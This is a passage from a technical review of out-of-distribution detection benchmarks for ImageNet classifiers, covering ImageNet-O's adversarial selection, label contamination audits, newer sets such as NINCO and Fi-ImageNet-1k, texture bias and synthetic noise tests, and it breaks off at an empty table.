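Every detector that depends on the classifier's confidence, or on the large activations that tend to accompany it, scores 13 to 17 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O. Residual, which measures whether the features combine in an unusual way, scores higher on ImageNet-O, and ViM, which includes Residual, loses only 2 points. Filtering images by confidence would produce this pattern. ViM and MSP are practically tied on OpenImage-O, but ViM leads by almost 14 points on ImageNet-O.

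The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets also differ in their sources and subjects. ViM also does very well on Textures and Noise, which nobody selected against a classifier, so selection can't be the only reason for its success. But MSP does better than ViM on Near-ImageNet-200, another set made without such a filter, accepting 59.74% of the images while ViM accepts 80.30%. Someone who had only the ImageNet-O scores would choose ViM, which would be a bad choice for photographs of closely related classes.

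ViM combines Residual and Energy and beats both on ImageNet-O, even though Residual is a weak detector there and Energy is slightly worse than MSP. Two mediocre scores can combine into a good one if they fail on different images. The filter removed images that a confidence score could have caught, but it did not use Residual, so Residual can still help detect the images that remain. SIRC benefits in the same way, accepting 50.81% of ImageNet-O when it combines softmax entropy with Residual, compared with 57.02% for entropy alone.

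Small gaps in the column deserve little weight. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that, at a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR@95 for a test set of $n$ images is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or about 1.1 percentage points for ImageNet-O's 2,000 images. The 2-point gap between MSP and Energy is therefore not much larger than the noise from the choice of images, although the error in the gap is somewhat smaller when both detectors tend to fail on the same images. The order also reverses on the all-ID count, which is 80.96% for MSP and 74.47% for Energy.

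### When five networks disagree

ImageNet-O also produced an exception in the second paper by Xia and Bouganis, which tests an old intuition about ensembles. An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. The intuition is that nothing forces the networks to agree on images far from the training data, so their disagreement should reveal OOD images.

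The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. With $M$ networks that give probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_M$ for an image, and with $H$ for entropy, it is

$$\text{MI} = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[P_m]$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions, so MI is high only when the networks make confident predictions that conflict. If two networks both split their probability evenly between two classes, the averaged prediction and each separate prediction have 1 bit of entropy, and MI is zero. If one network instead gives 90% to "corkscrew" and the other gives 90% to "whistle", the averaged prediction still has 1 bit, but each separate prediction has only 0.47 bits, so MI is 0.53 bits.

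That requirement is why the intuition fails on most of the test sets. Each network's prediction tends to be uncertain on an unfamiliar photograph, and when all the predictions are uncertain, they have little room to disagree. On iNaturalist, thresholding on the MI of five networks accepts 90.05% of the OOD images (all-ID count), while thresholding on the entropy of a single network accepts 59.22%. The five networks also do worse than one on average over all nine sets, accepting 78.84% compared with 62.12%.

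On ImageNet-O, MI was the best of the ensemble's softmax-based measures. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the adversarial selection is responsible. The photographs were chosen because they make a network confident, so each member of the ensemble is more confident on them than on other OOD images, and confident networks can disagree strongly. They mention that measures of disagreement such as MI also catch a similar effect in machine translation, where a model sometimes copies a foreign sentence instead of translating it and is overconfident about the result.

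They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. It fits the toy model with one refinement. Overconfidence seems to transfer from one network to the next, often without the particular wrong answer. If all five networks had mistaken a photograph for the same class with the same high confidence, MI would have been close to zero. One could check this refinement by counting how often the networks give an ImageNet-O image the same label.

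A team that tested only on ImageNet-O would conclude that its detector should measure disagreement. That detector would miss nine out of ten of the iNaturalist images, which show plants.

### The dispute over adversarial selection

The case for selecting test images against a model is that average performance on easy images hides faults. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A and found recurring mistakes. Networks mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders) and metal for sundials. They associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In a video of an American alligator swimming, the predicted label changed from frame to frame, to cliff, lynx or fox squirrel. The paper suggests that some of the same tendencies may explain the poor results on ImageNet-O.

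Images selected against one model can help explain why classifiers fail. Li and colleagues examined which regions of 100 random ImageNet-A images influenced a network's predictions. In about 70% of the images it misclassified, the regions that drove the wrong answer did not overlap the object at all, which helped lead them to the background as a cause. This pattern would have been much harder to find in an ordinary test set, where the classifier is right nine times out of ten.

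The argument against selecting images this way is that the resulting set can be good for finding faults but bad for ranking models. The most thorough evidence comes from language processing. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered each of four existing test sets with 18 different models in turn. The filter trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations, deletes the test examples that most of them get right, and repeats this on the rest. The researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

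The filtered tests were harder for every model. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, sometimes a lot. When the filter used the same pretrained model that a tested model was based on, the tested model never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places.

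Part of this reshuffling is unavoidable, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. Once only very hard examples remain, all models score close to chance, and a few answers determine which model ranks first. The same problem affects the original ImageNet-O figures, which mostly lie between 15% and 25%, with chance at 16.67%. VGG-19 scores higher than ResNet-50 there, though it is the older design and the weaker classifier. The gap is only 0.6 points, so it is weak evidence that ResNet-50 was penalized for resembling the network used to filter the images.

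Filtering with a stronger model also left MNLI sentence pairs on which the five people who had labelled each pair agreed less. Some of these pairs may be ambiguous and others mislabelled, so the comparison between models then depends on the examples with the least certain answers. ImageNet-O has a similar problem. Its filter keeps images that the model confidently assigns to a class it was trained on, so a photograph that does show an object from one of those classes passes easily.

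These experiments concern the accuracy of language models, so they don't directly measure what happened to detector scores on ImageNet-O. The distortion may be larger for images, because filters in language processing usually remove the easiest examples, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, while theirs kept only the hardest. However, their rankings within a family of networks look sensible, and many users may need only a rough ranking.

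Phang and colleagues would keep such test sets, but they recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model used to build it. They also consider filtering with several different models at once, which might spread the penalty more evenly but would still favour contentious examples. For ImageNet-O, their recommendation means that a ResNet-50 result with MSP should not be the baseline a new method has to beat. It often is, because ResNet-50 is the field's default network and MSP its default score.

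### ImageNet-O for current models

Researchers still use ImageNet-O as a hard test. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes it among five OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and describes it as "sufficiently challenging". It is still hard for a ResNet-50, where even the best detector Rozumnyi and colleagues tried accepts more than two thirds of the images as in-distribution. But for EVA02-L, the strongest classifier in their comparison, the best detector reaches an AUROC of 95.8%.

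With EVA02-L, ImageNet-O is no longer among the hardest sets. The table gives the best detector's FPR@95 (all-ID count, here and below) on some of the sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared.

| OOD set | FPR@95 with EVA02-L (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 |
| NINCO | 16.9 |
| **ImageNet-O** | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 |
| Textures | 21.2 |
| Places | 25.3 |
| Species | 40.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 |

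The comparison with ImageNet-OOD is the most informative, because both sets come from ImageNet-21K but only ImageNet-O was filtered for images on which a ResNet-50 made confident mistakes. For EVA02-L, the two sets are about equally hard, and ImageNet-O is now easier than Textures, the kind of set it was meant to improve on. The toy model predicts something like this, because as new models' mistakes become less correlated with those of the old ResNet-50, the selected images become about as hard as unselected ones. Some of these sets also contain objects from the training classes, which inflate error rates by different amounts, so small differences in the table mean little.

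Other models fit this account less well. NINCO is a useful comparison because it was not built around one network's confident mistakes. ResNet-50's error rate is 9.8 points higher on ImageNet-O than on NINCO, and EVA02-L's is only 1.1 points higher, as expected. But the gap is 12.5 points for DINOv3-7B, one of the newest models and by far the largest. Newer models evidently don't all lose the old weaknesses at the same rate, and this comparison doesn't show why.

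Fi-ImageNet-1k, at the bottom of the table, also consists of images selected because they were misclassified, but by people rather than by a network. Rozumnyi and colleagues built it from 655 photographs in the ImageNet-1K validation set that the original annotators had accepted under a wrong label. For example, a Denison barb, a small striped fish, was labeled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as a different breed of dog or a similar instrument.

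Scores on this set have improved much less with better models. FPR@95 falls only from 80.2% with ResNet-50 to 64.4% with the best of the eight ImageNet-trained classifiers, while on ImageNet-O, EVA02-L's error rate is almost three quarters lower than ResNet-50's. One obvious reason is that the classes closely resemble each other. Another may be that the classifiers' training labels were produced in the same way as the validation labels. If annotators accepted a Denison barb as an electric ray in the validation set, they probably made similar mistakes in the training set, and a network that has learned those mistakes will treat such photographs as in-distribution however good its features are.

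## Test images that contain ImageNet objects after all

The ImageNet-O error rates quoted so far are correct only if all 2,000 of its images are OOD. If a photograph shows a cucumber and the classifier has a cucumber class, a detector that accepts the photograph is right, but the test counts this as an error. To check how often this happens, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and looked through them by hand for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. They left unclear images out of the calculation.

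| OOD set | Images that show an ImageNet-1K object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| **ImageNet-O** | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5 |

ImageNet-O has a smaller share of images containing ImageNet objects than the other four audited sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, where the share ranges from 32.1% to 53.4%. The students who picked its images by hand probably caught many such cases but evidently missed some.

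The 20.2% is estimated from a sample of 400 ImageNet-O images. Of these, 309 were clean, which implies that about 78 contained an object from a training class and 13 were unclear. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.202 \times 0.798 / 387} \approx 0.02$, so the true share could easily be 4 points higher or lower. The unclear images add less uncertainty, since counting all 13 as clean would give 19.5% and counting all 13 as contaminated would give 22.8%.

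### Overlapping labels and objects in the background

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways for trained objects to get into an OOD set. One is categorical contamination, where a class in the source collection means the same as a trained class or falls inside it. Deleting the trained labels from ImageNet-O's source left "analytical balance", which is a kind of scale, and "pickle", which overlaps with the trained class "cucumber". *ImageNet-OOD* gives another example, "pastry dough", which falls under the trained class "dough". The hayfield images in Places show hay, which is also a trained class.

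A program could catch some of these overlaps by looking up each label in WordNet, but WordNet's hierarchy has gaps. It doesn't list "police dog" as a parent or child of any other dog class, although most photographs with that label show German shepherds, which are one of the training classes.

Incidental contamination happens when an image's label is outside the trained classes but the photograph also shows an object from one of them. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, and a picture of the sky may include an aeroplane. Many "striped" images in Textures show a zebra. Comparing class names can't reveal these objects. Wang and colleagues, who introduced ViM, had already removed four categories from Textures (bubbly, cobwebbed, honeycombed and spiralled) because they matched trained classes, but about 20% of the remaining images contained a trained object.

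### Penalties for recognising a real object

Contamination raises some detectors' error rates more than others, which makes it more harmful. Bitterwolf and colleagues show why the effect is uneven by comparing a Vision Transformer (ViT) with a weaker ResNet-50, both using MSP. For both models, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images happens to be a confidence of 38%.

One test photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The ViT identifies the pole, which is a trained class, with more than 38% confidence, and this counts as a false acceptance. The ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so its detector rejects the image, which counts as a success. Another photograph shows a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges behind it. The ViT predicts "orange", which again counts as an error. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but because its confidence is low,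 the test counts the result as a correct rejection.

The second example is more debatable than the first. Someone looking for unfamiliar animals would want the flying fox flagged, and the ViT's answer, "orange", ignores it. Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, count an image as in-distribution if it shows any object from a training class. Because the right response depends on what the user wants, a photograph like this is a poor test item, and the case for removing it is stronger than the case for scoring "orange" as correct.

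The size of the distortion follows from simple counting. Let $p$ be the share of contaminated images in the set, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of genuinely OOD images that it accepts. Out of $n$ images it accepts $pn \times a$ contaminated ones and $(1-p)n \times f$ clean ones. Dividing the total by $n$ gives the error rate that the test reports:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{observed}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

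The test is meant to measure $f$. A perfect detector has $f = 0$. If it accepts contaminated images as readily as other ID images, then $a = 0.95$. On ImageNet-O, where $p = 0.202$, its observed error rate would be $0.202 \times 0.95$, or about 19%. It would be 24% on Textures and 57% on Places.

Subtracting $f$ from both sides shows who loses most:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{observed}} - f = p\,(a - f)$$

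Contamination worsens a detector's score more when the gap between $a$ and $f$ is larger. The gap is large for a detector that accepts ID images and rejects OOD ones, but almost zero for one that accepts nearly everything, so that detector's score barely changes. Bitterwolf and colleagues' measurements on their ImageNet-O sample fit this pattern. The last column is calculated from the other two and covers the 91 images they removed, including the unclear ones.

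| Model and score | FPR@95, all 400 images (%) | FPR@95, 309 clean images (%) | Accepted among the 91 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 96.0 | 95.5 | 98 |
| ViT, MSP | 63.0 | 58.3 | 79 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 35.2 | 29.1 | 56 |

Cleaning the sample hardly changes the ResNet-50's result, but it improves the ViT's by 4.7 points with MSP and 6.1 with Mahalanobis. With MSP, the ViT's lead over the ResNet-50 grows from 33 points to 37.

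Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the contaminated images and 20% of the clean ones, while detector B accepts 40% and 30%. A is better on both groups of images. But if the contaminated fraction is $p = 0.202$, A's observed error rate is 35.2% and B's is 32.0%, so B appears better.

### Scores below the floor

A detector can have an error rate below the supposedly perfect detector's 19%. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector for EVA02-L has an observed error rate of 18.0% on the full ImageNet-O, which is possible only because it also rejects many of the contaminated images. On the 309 clean images its error rate is 12.3%. Putting both figures into the formula gives an $a$ of about 0.4. This estimate is rough, since with a sample of 309 images $a$ could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.55, but it is far below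 0.95.

A likely reason is that many of the trained objects are small, half hidden or in the background, so they have little effect on the classifier's output. Rejecting those images is a mistake under the audit's definition of ID, but the test counts it as correct. If a later version of EVA02-L recognized every such object and was otherwise unchanged, its observed error rate on ImageNet-O would rise from 18% to 29%.

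Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven sets. The error rate fell on all of them after cleaning, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The rate fell from 21.2% to 9.7% on Textures and from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species. The detector with the lowest error changed on seven of the eleven sets. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the clean samples contain only 151 to 383 images each.

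### The share depends on the class list

The audit's 20.2% applies to classifiers with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. For a classifier with 200 classes, a photograph of a pickle is a legitimate OOD image unless "cucumber" is one of the 200.

If the stray objects were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, about 4% of ImageNet-O would show an object from any given 200 classes, and the floor for a perfect detector would drop from 19% to about 4%. The 200 classes that Hendrycks and colleagues used probably have more than an even share of the stray objects, because their filter favoured photographs that show one of those classes. Xia and Bouganis trained on a different 200, for which the audit gives no count, so subtracting 19 points from their ImageNet-O results would be wrong. The right correction is probably much smaller.

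### Checking every image

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires looking at the images, because an automatic filter would need the same ability that the set is supposed to test. Their own set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose each class after reading WordNet definitions, species records and Wikipedia. For instance, the northern elephant seal does not count as a sea lion, partly because it lacks external ears. They then inspected every image, with a ViT's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the ImageNet classes, and discarded any image with a visible or possible ImageNet object. They also released the 2,715 clean images from their audit and a set of synthetic images for simple checks.

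The classes differ widely in difficulty. A detector that uses a ViT and the Mahalanobis score accepts none of the California pitcher plants but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network usually classifies as sea lions. It also accepts 84% of the donuts, which the network confuses with bagels. The average acceptance rate over the 64 classes is 27.5%.

That average is less certain than one might expect from 5,879 images. If the images were all independent, its standard error would be about 0.6 points, but a detector's results on images of the same species tend to be similar. Treating the 64 classes as the sample gives a standard error of almost 4 points, and even this assumes that the classes were drawn at random. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead chose them to be varied and challenging, because there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter to sample from. They recommend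 publishing the result for each class as well as the average, so that users can look up the kinds of images they care about.

### Keeping the source constant

Most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may respond to their source instead of their content. *ImageNet-OOD* warns of this. In one of the paper's examples, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but made ViM score the image as much more OOD.

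ImageNet-OOD therefore also draws on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O, but excludes far more than the 1,000 trained labels. Its builders removed every class above or below a trained class in WordNet. They also removed everything WordNet classifies as an organism, because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent. Finally, they dealt with classes that might count as new examples of a broad category the network has already learned. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, for example, may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it is unclear whether a cat should count as OOD.

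For the final selection, people spent 20 hours comparing the remaining classes with ImageNet-1K, looking at 50 random images at a time. They dropped classes that they couldn't reliably distinguish from ImageNet-1K classes in photographs. For example, violas differ from violins mainly in size. Nearly all the "aqualung" images show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet-1K class. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

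After choosing the classes for this set, the builders spent six hours removing individual images that might have the wrong label. If one person did this, they had less than a second per image, which is enough to spot an obvious error but perhaps not a plate at the edge of the frame. Categorical contamination should be rare, but some incidental contamination probably remains. The set also contains no animals or plants, so it can't show whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar dog breed, even though dog breeds make up more than a tenth of ImageNet-1K.

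### Using ImageNet's own labelling errors

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced in September 2026, does include such cases, and its images come from the same collection process as the ID images. They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and left 2,597 without any class. Two annotators independently examined each of these 2,597 images, with access to a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and lists of trained classes that people or models might confuse with the object. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image entered the set only if all three agreed.

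The new annotators judged only 655 images, from 522 classes, to be OOD. They found an ImageNet-1K object in another 962, and 980 remained ambiguous. The ReImageNet annotators had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class, but the new annotators found an object from one of those classes in 197 of them (42%). These were the hardest images in the collection, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. It does show that even experienced annotators overlook trained classes when they have 1,000 to remember, and the ImageNet-O auditors faced the same difficulty.

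The 655 images show that the ID data is contaminated too. Researchers had been using them as ID images, so a detector that correctly rejected one was marked wrong. The effect is limited because they make up only 1.3% of the validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded them and the ambiguous images from their ID data.

The set's main limitation is its size. With 655 images, an error rate can be off by almost 4 percentage points either way through sampling alone. Most classes have a single image, so the results can't reliably show which kinds of objects a detector misses.

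### Current models on the three sets

The next table gives FPR@95 in percent (all-ID count) for the best of the 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried with each classifier.

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3 | 40.7 | 68.7 |
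| DINOv3-7B | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 |

DINOv3-7B is among the best on NINCO and among the worst on ImageNet-OOD. It also does much worse on ImageNet-O than on NINCO. The adversarial selection of ImageNet-O's images is probably not the main reason for that gap, since the model does even worse on ImageNet-OOD, which was not filtered against a ResNet-50.

Two other explanations seem plausible. DINOv3-7B may be good at detecting that NINCO's photographs come from a different source, as the warning about covariate shift suggests. Or the other modern classifiers may have an advantage on ImageNet-OOD because, unlike the two DINO models, they were trained on ImageNet-21K's labels. The DINO models have the largest gaps between NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, which fits the second explanation, but two models are not much evidence.

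On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best classifier trained on ImageNet-1K still accepts 64.4% of the images. The paper's abstract gives a lowest error rate of 51%, which comes from SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model that needs no training on ImageNet.

SigLIP2-g reached 51% with the help of extra names, as in the tests on ImageNet-O. For an image $x$, let $s(x,t)$ be its similarity to a name $t$. The detector score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the trained classes:

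$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{ID}} e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\sum_{t \in \text{ID}} e^{s(x,t)/\tau} + \sum_{t \in \text{extra}} e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, so even small differences in similarity have a large effect on the score. If the extra names include "Denison barb", a photograph of that fish should match that name better than it matches "electric ray", which lowers the photograph's score. The result depends strongly on which names the list contains.

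| Names given to SigLIP2-g | FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K classes only | 71.8 |
| plus 5,000 WordNet terms | 68.9 |
| plus about 19,600 lookalikes from GPT-5.4 | 51.3 |
| plus both lists | 51.2 |
| plus the correct names of the test images | 6.0 |

The abstract leaves out the result in the last row, which does not come from a usable detector. The WordNet terms help little because the method picks terms far from the trained classes. GPT-5.4 instead wrote about 20 easily confused neighbours for each class, and these are much closer to what this set contains.

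On average, the vision-language models have a lower error rate than the ImageNet-trained classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k but a higher one on NINCO. With both lists of extra names, eight vision-language models average 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 69.7% for eight classifiers. On NINCO, the vision-language models average 40.7% and the classifiers 27.9%.

GPT-5.4's role in building the test is a reason for some caution about the 51%. The annotators used its descriptions to help name the objects, and excluded images they could not name. The remaining images may therefore show objects that GPT-5.4 identifies unusually well, which would make its lists of lookalikes more useful here than for unfamiliar objects in general.

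## Texture and noise images

NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k test detectors with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Two of the sets Xia and Bouganis used contain hardly any objects. Textures consists of pictures of patterns, and Noise consists of random pixels. A person can easily tell either kind from a photograph of a dog, but MSP with a ResNet-50 classifies 37% of the textures and 57% of the noise images as in-distribution.

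### A dataset for putting patterns into words

The texture images come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) built for a purpose unrelated to OOD detection. *Describing Textures in the Wild* presents it as a way to teach computers to describe patterns in words, for example that a shirt is striped or an animal's skin is scaly. The words describe appearance rather than material, so "veined" fits both a leaf and a slab of marble.

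The Describable Textures Dataset began with 98 English words that earlier research had identified as covering most textures. The researchers dropped words such as "corrugated", which describes the shape of a surface, and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "corkscrewed". That left 47 words, from "banded" to "zigzagged". They searched Google and Flickr for these and related terms and collected about 100,000 images. Paid online workers removed poor-quality images and any not almost entirely filled by a texture, then voted on how well the rest matched their word. The researchers checked about 200 of the top-voted images for each word and kept 120, for a total of 5,640.

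The texture images were not chosen to avoid ImageNet's classes, which explains the contamination described earlier. Xia and Bouganis used the reduced version, which has 5,160 images covering 43 patterns.

The set is useful as an OOD test because the texture must fill the picture. Most of the images show no outline of an object, so a classifier can use only surface detail. A classifier that recognises leopards mainly by their spots may confidently label a spotted fabric as a leopard. It should be less confident if it also relies on the head and legs. The test should therefore be harder the more a classifier relies on texture.

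### Do networks recognise objects by their texture?

The best-known evidence that ImageNet-trained networks rely on texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed a ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin, and it classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. They then used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture and repaints them with the surface pattern of another, to give a cat an elephant's skin. People still saw a cat, but the network's top prediction was again "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was in its top three.

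Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images from 16 categories in which shape and texture conflicted. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, while 77.9% of a ResNet-50's matched the texture. AlexNet's texture share was lower, at 57.1%. Training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%.

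Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred textures brought colours and pieces of contour with them. The textures also covered the background, which gives texture extra weight in a network that combines evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

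In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues damaged one kind of image information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% after a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% after the researchers cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. With the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The researchers conclude that older convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts.

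The comparison is not clear-cut because the two manipulations did unequal damage. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter at almost the same setting leaves about 52% of the fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the edge structure. Even a network that relies equally on texture and shape should lose less accuracy when half of the texture is removed than when most of the shape is removed.

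The most recent paper, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), criticizes both sides. When 88 people tried to identify the objects and textures in the original conflicting images, their agreement on the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, their top answer matched the texture in 21% of cases and the shape in 4% on average, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. The usual ratio of texture to shape answers does not show this. Kim and colleagues also object that the method of Burgert and colleagues does not fully account for low-level texture.

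The replacement test presents one kind of information at a time. It uses pure patterns from ten classes with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral, and pure shapes from ten others, such as hourglasses. The same networks identified 63% of the patterns and 46% of the shapes, so a pattern alone is often enough when a class has a distinctive one. The results don't show which kind of information the networks prefer, because the patterns and shapes came from different classes.

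Whether networks prefer texture to shape is still unsettled. But there is good evidence that a picture without an object can produce a confident label if its pattern resembles that of a trained class, and this weaker claim matters more for OOD detection. Most pictures in the Describable Textures Dataset probably don't come that close, because polka dots and zigzags aren't distinctive of any ImageNet class. The detection results are consistent with this, since MSP accepts 36.61% of Textures and 43.55% of OpenImage-O's web photographs.

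### The recipe for Noise

Xia and Bouganis generated the Noise set with a short program, which repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a number $g$ from a standard normal distribution and set the standard deviation for this image to $\sigma = g^2$.
2. Draw a width $w$ at random from the whole numbers 2 to 256, each equally likely.
3. Fill a square of $w \times w$ pixels by drawing every red, green and blue value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
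4. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, then convert them to the usual 256 brightness levels.
5. Enlarge the square to 256 × 256 pixels with Lanczos interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels smoothly.

The noise images vary much more than the static on an old television because the standard deviation is $g^2$. It is below 0.1 when $|g| < \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, which happens 24.8% of the time, and above 1 when $|g| > 1$, which happens 31.7% of the time.

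| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Share of images (%) | Appearance before enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 8 | flat grey |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 17 | grey with faint coloured grain |
| 0.1 to 1 | 43 | coloured noise of medium to high contrast |
| above 1 | 32 | mostly fully on or fully off values |

The last row follows from step 4, which changes every value that lies more than 0.5 from the mean. The share of such values is

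$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\sigma = 1$ this is already 62%, and at $\sigma = 4$ it is 90%. A pixel whose three colour values are all 0 or 1 can take only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta.

The starting width matters as much as the contrast. A square that starts 256 pixels wide keeps its fine static, while one that starts 8 pixels wide becomes soft blobs of colour about 32 pixels across. About half of the images grow to at least twice their original width. In greatly enlarged images, neighbouring pixels nearly match, as they do in photographs, so a detector could not catch all of Noise just by checking whether adjacent pixels differ.

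A result on Noise is an average over all these kinds of image, so an error rate of 25% could mean that a detector misses a quarter of each kind, or that it catches everything except the grey squares.

### Results on the two sets

The next table gives FPR@95 in percent on the correct-only count, averaged over five ResNet-50 networks.

| Detector | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 36.61 | 56.83 |
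| Softmax entropy | 30.79 | 51.63 |
| Energy | 22.50 | 29.05 |
| Feature norm | 39.67 | 13.51 |
| GradNorm | 26.57 | 13.05 |
| Residual | 46.63 | 20.92 |
| SIRC (entropy with Residual) | 15.70 | 4.89 |
| **ViM** | **7.62** | **0.31** |

The two scores that use only the softmax do worst on Noise, and ViM does best on both sets. ViM's 0.31% on Noise is 31 of the 10,000 images, compared with 5,683 for MSP. Some other gaps in the table are less certain, since Energy's result on Noise varies a lot between networks trained from different random seeds.

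The feature norm contains no information about classes, but it rejects more than 86% of the noise images, so these images must produce unusually weak activations. MSP can miss this because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so the classifier can still be confident if the few features that respond favour one class. Energy keeps that level and does better than MSP, but is less effective on these images than the feature norm alone.

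On Textures, the feature norm does slightly worse than MSP, so patterns evidently activate the network quite strongly, and weak activations don't explain the results. The combination of features may explain them instead. A ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the image before the final layer. For a photograph of a dog, that average mixes fur, eyes, grass and sky, while for a picture that repeats one pattern, it contains a few strong pattern features and little else. Training photographs seldom produce such an average, so part of it should lie outside the principal subspace that Residual uses. Xia and Bouganis did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because Residual alone still accepts almost half of the textures.

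As on ImageNet-O, ViM beats both scores it combines. If Energy and Residual failed independently, both would accept about 0.225 × 0.466 = 10.5% of the textures at their own thresholds. For Noise, the same calculation gives 6.1%. ViM accepts a smaller share of both sets while still accepting 95% of the correctly classified ID images. A rule that rejected an image for failing either threshold could reject up to 10% of those ID images. One reason for ViM's advantage is that it adds the two scores before applying a threshold, so an image that narrowly passes on each score can fail on the sum.

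### Seventeen tests that should be easy

ViM's near-perfect result on Noise might suggest that it can handle any image that is obviously not a photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested that idea with 17 kinds of computer-generated image, which they call "OOD unit-tests" after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. There are 400 images of each kind, with the same sizes and file formats as random ImageNet images. The kinds fall into four groups:

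- plain images: black, white, shades of grey, and single random colours
- stripes: three random colours, three colours with every channel fully on or off, many horizontal stripes, and many vertical ones
- pixel noise: uniform, Gaussian, fully on or off (Rademacher noise), and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled
- smooth images: three kinds of blurred noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and blobs

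Unlike Noise, this collection keeps each kind separate, so readers can see which kind a detector misses. The table gives FPR@95 in percent (all-ID count) on six of the tests for a ViT and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a newer design than ResNet-50.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colours | Horizontal stripes | On-off noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
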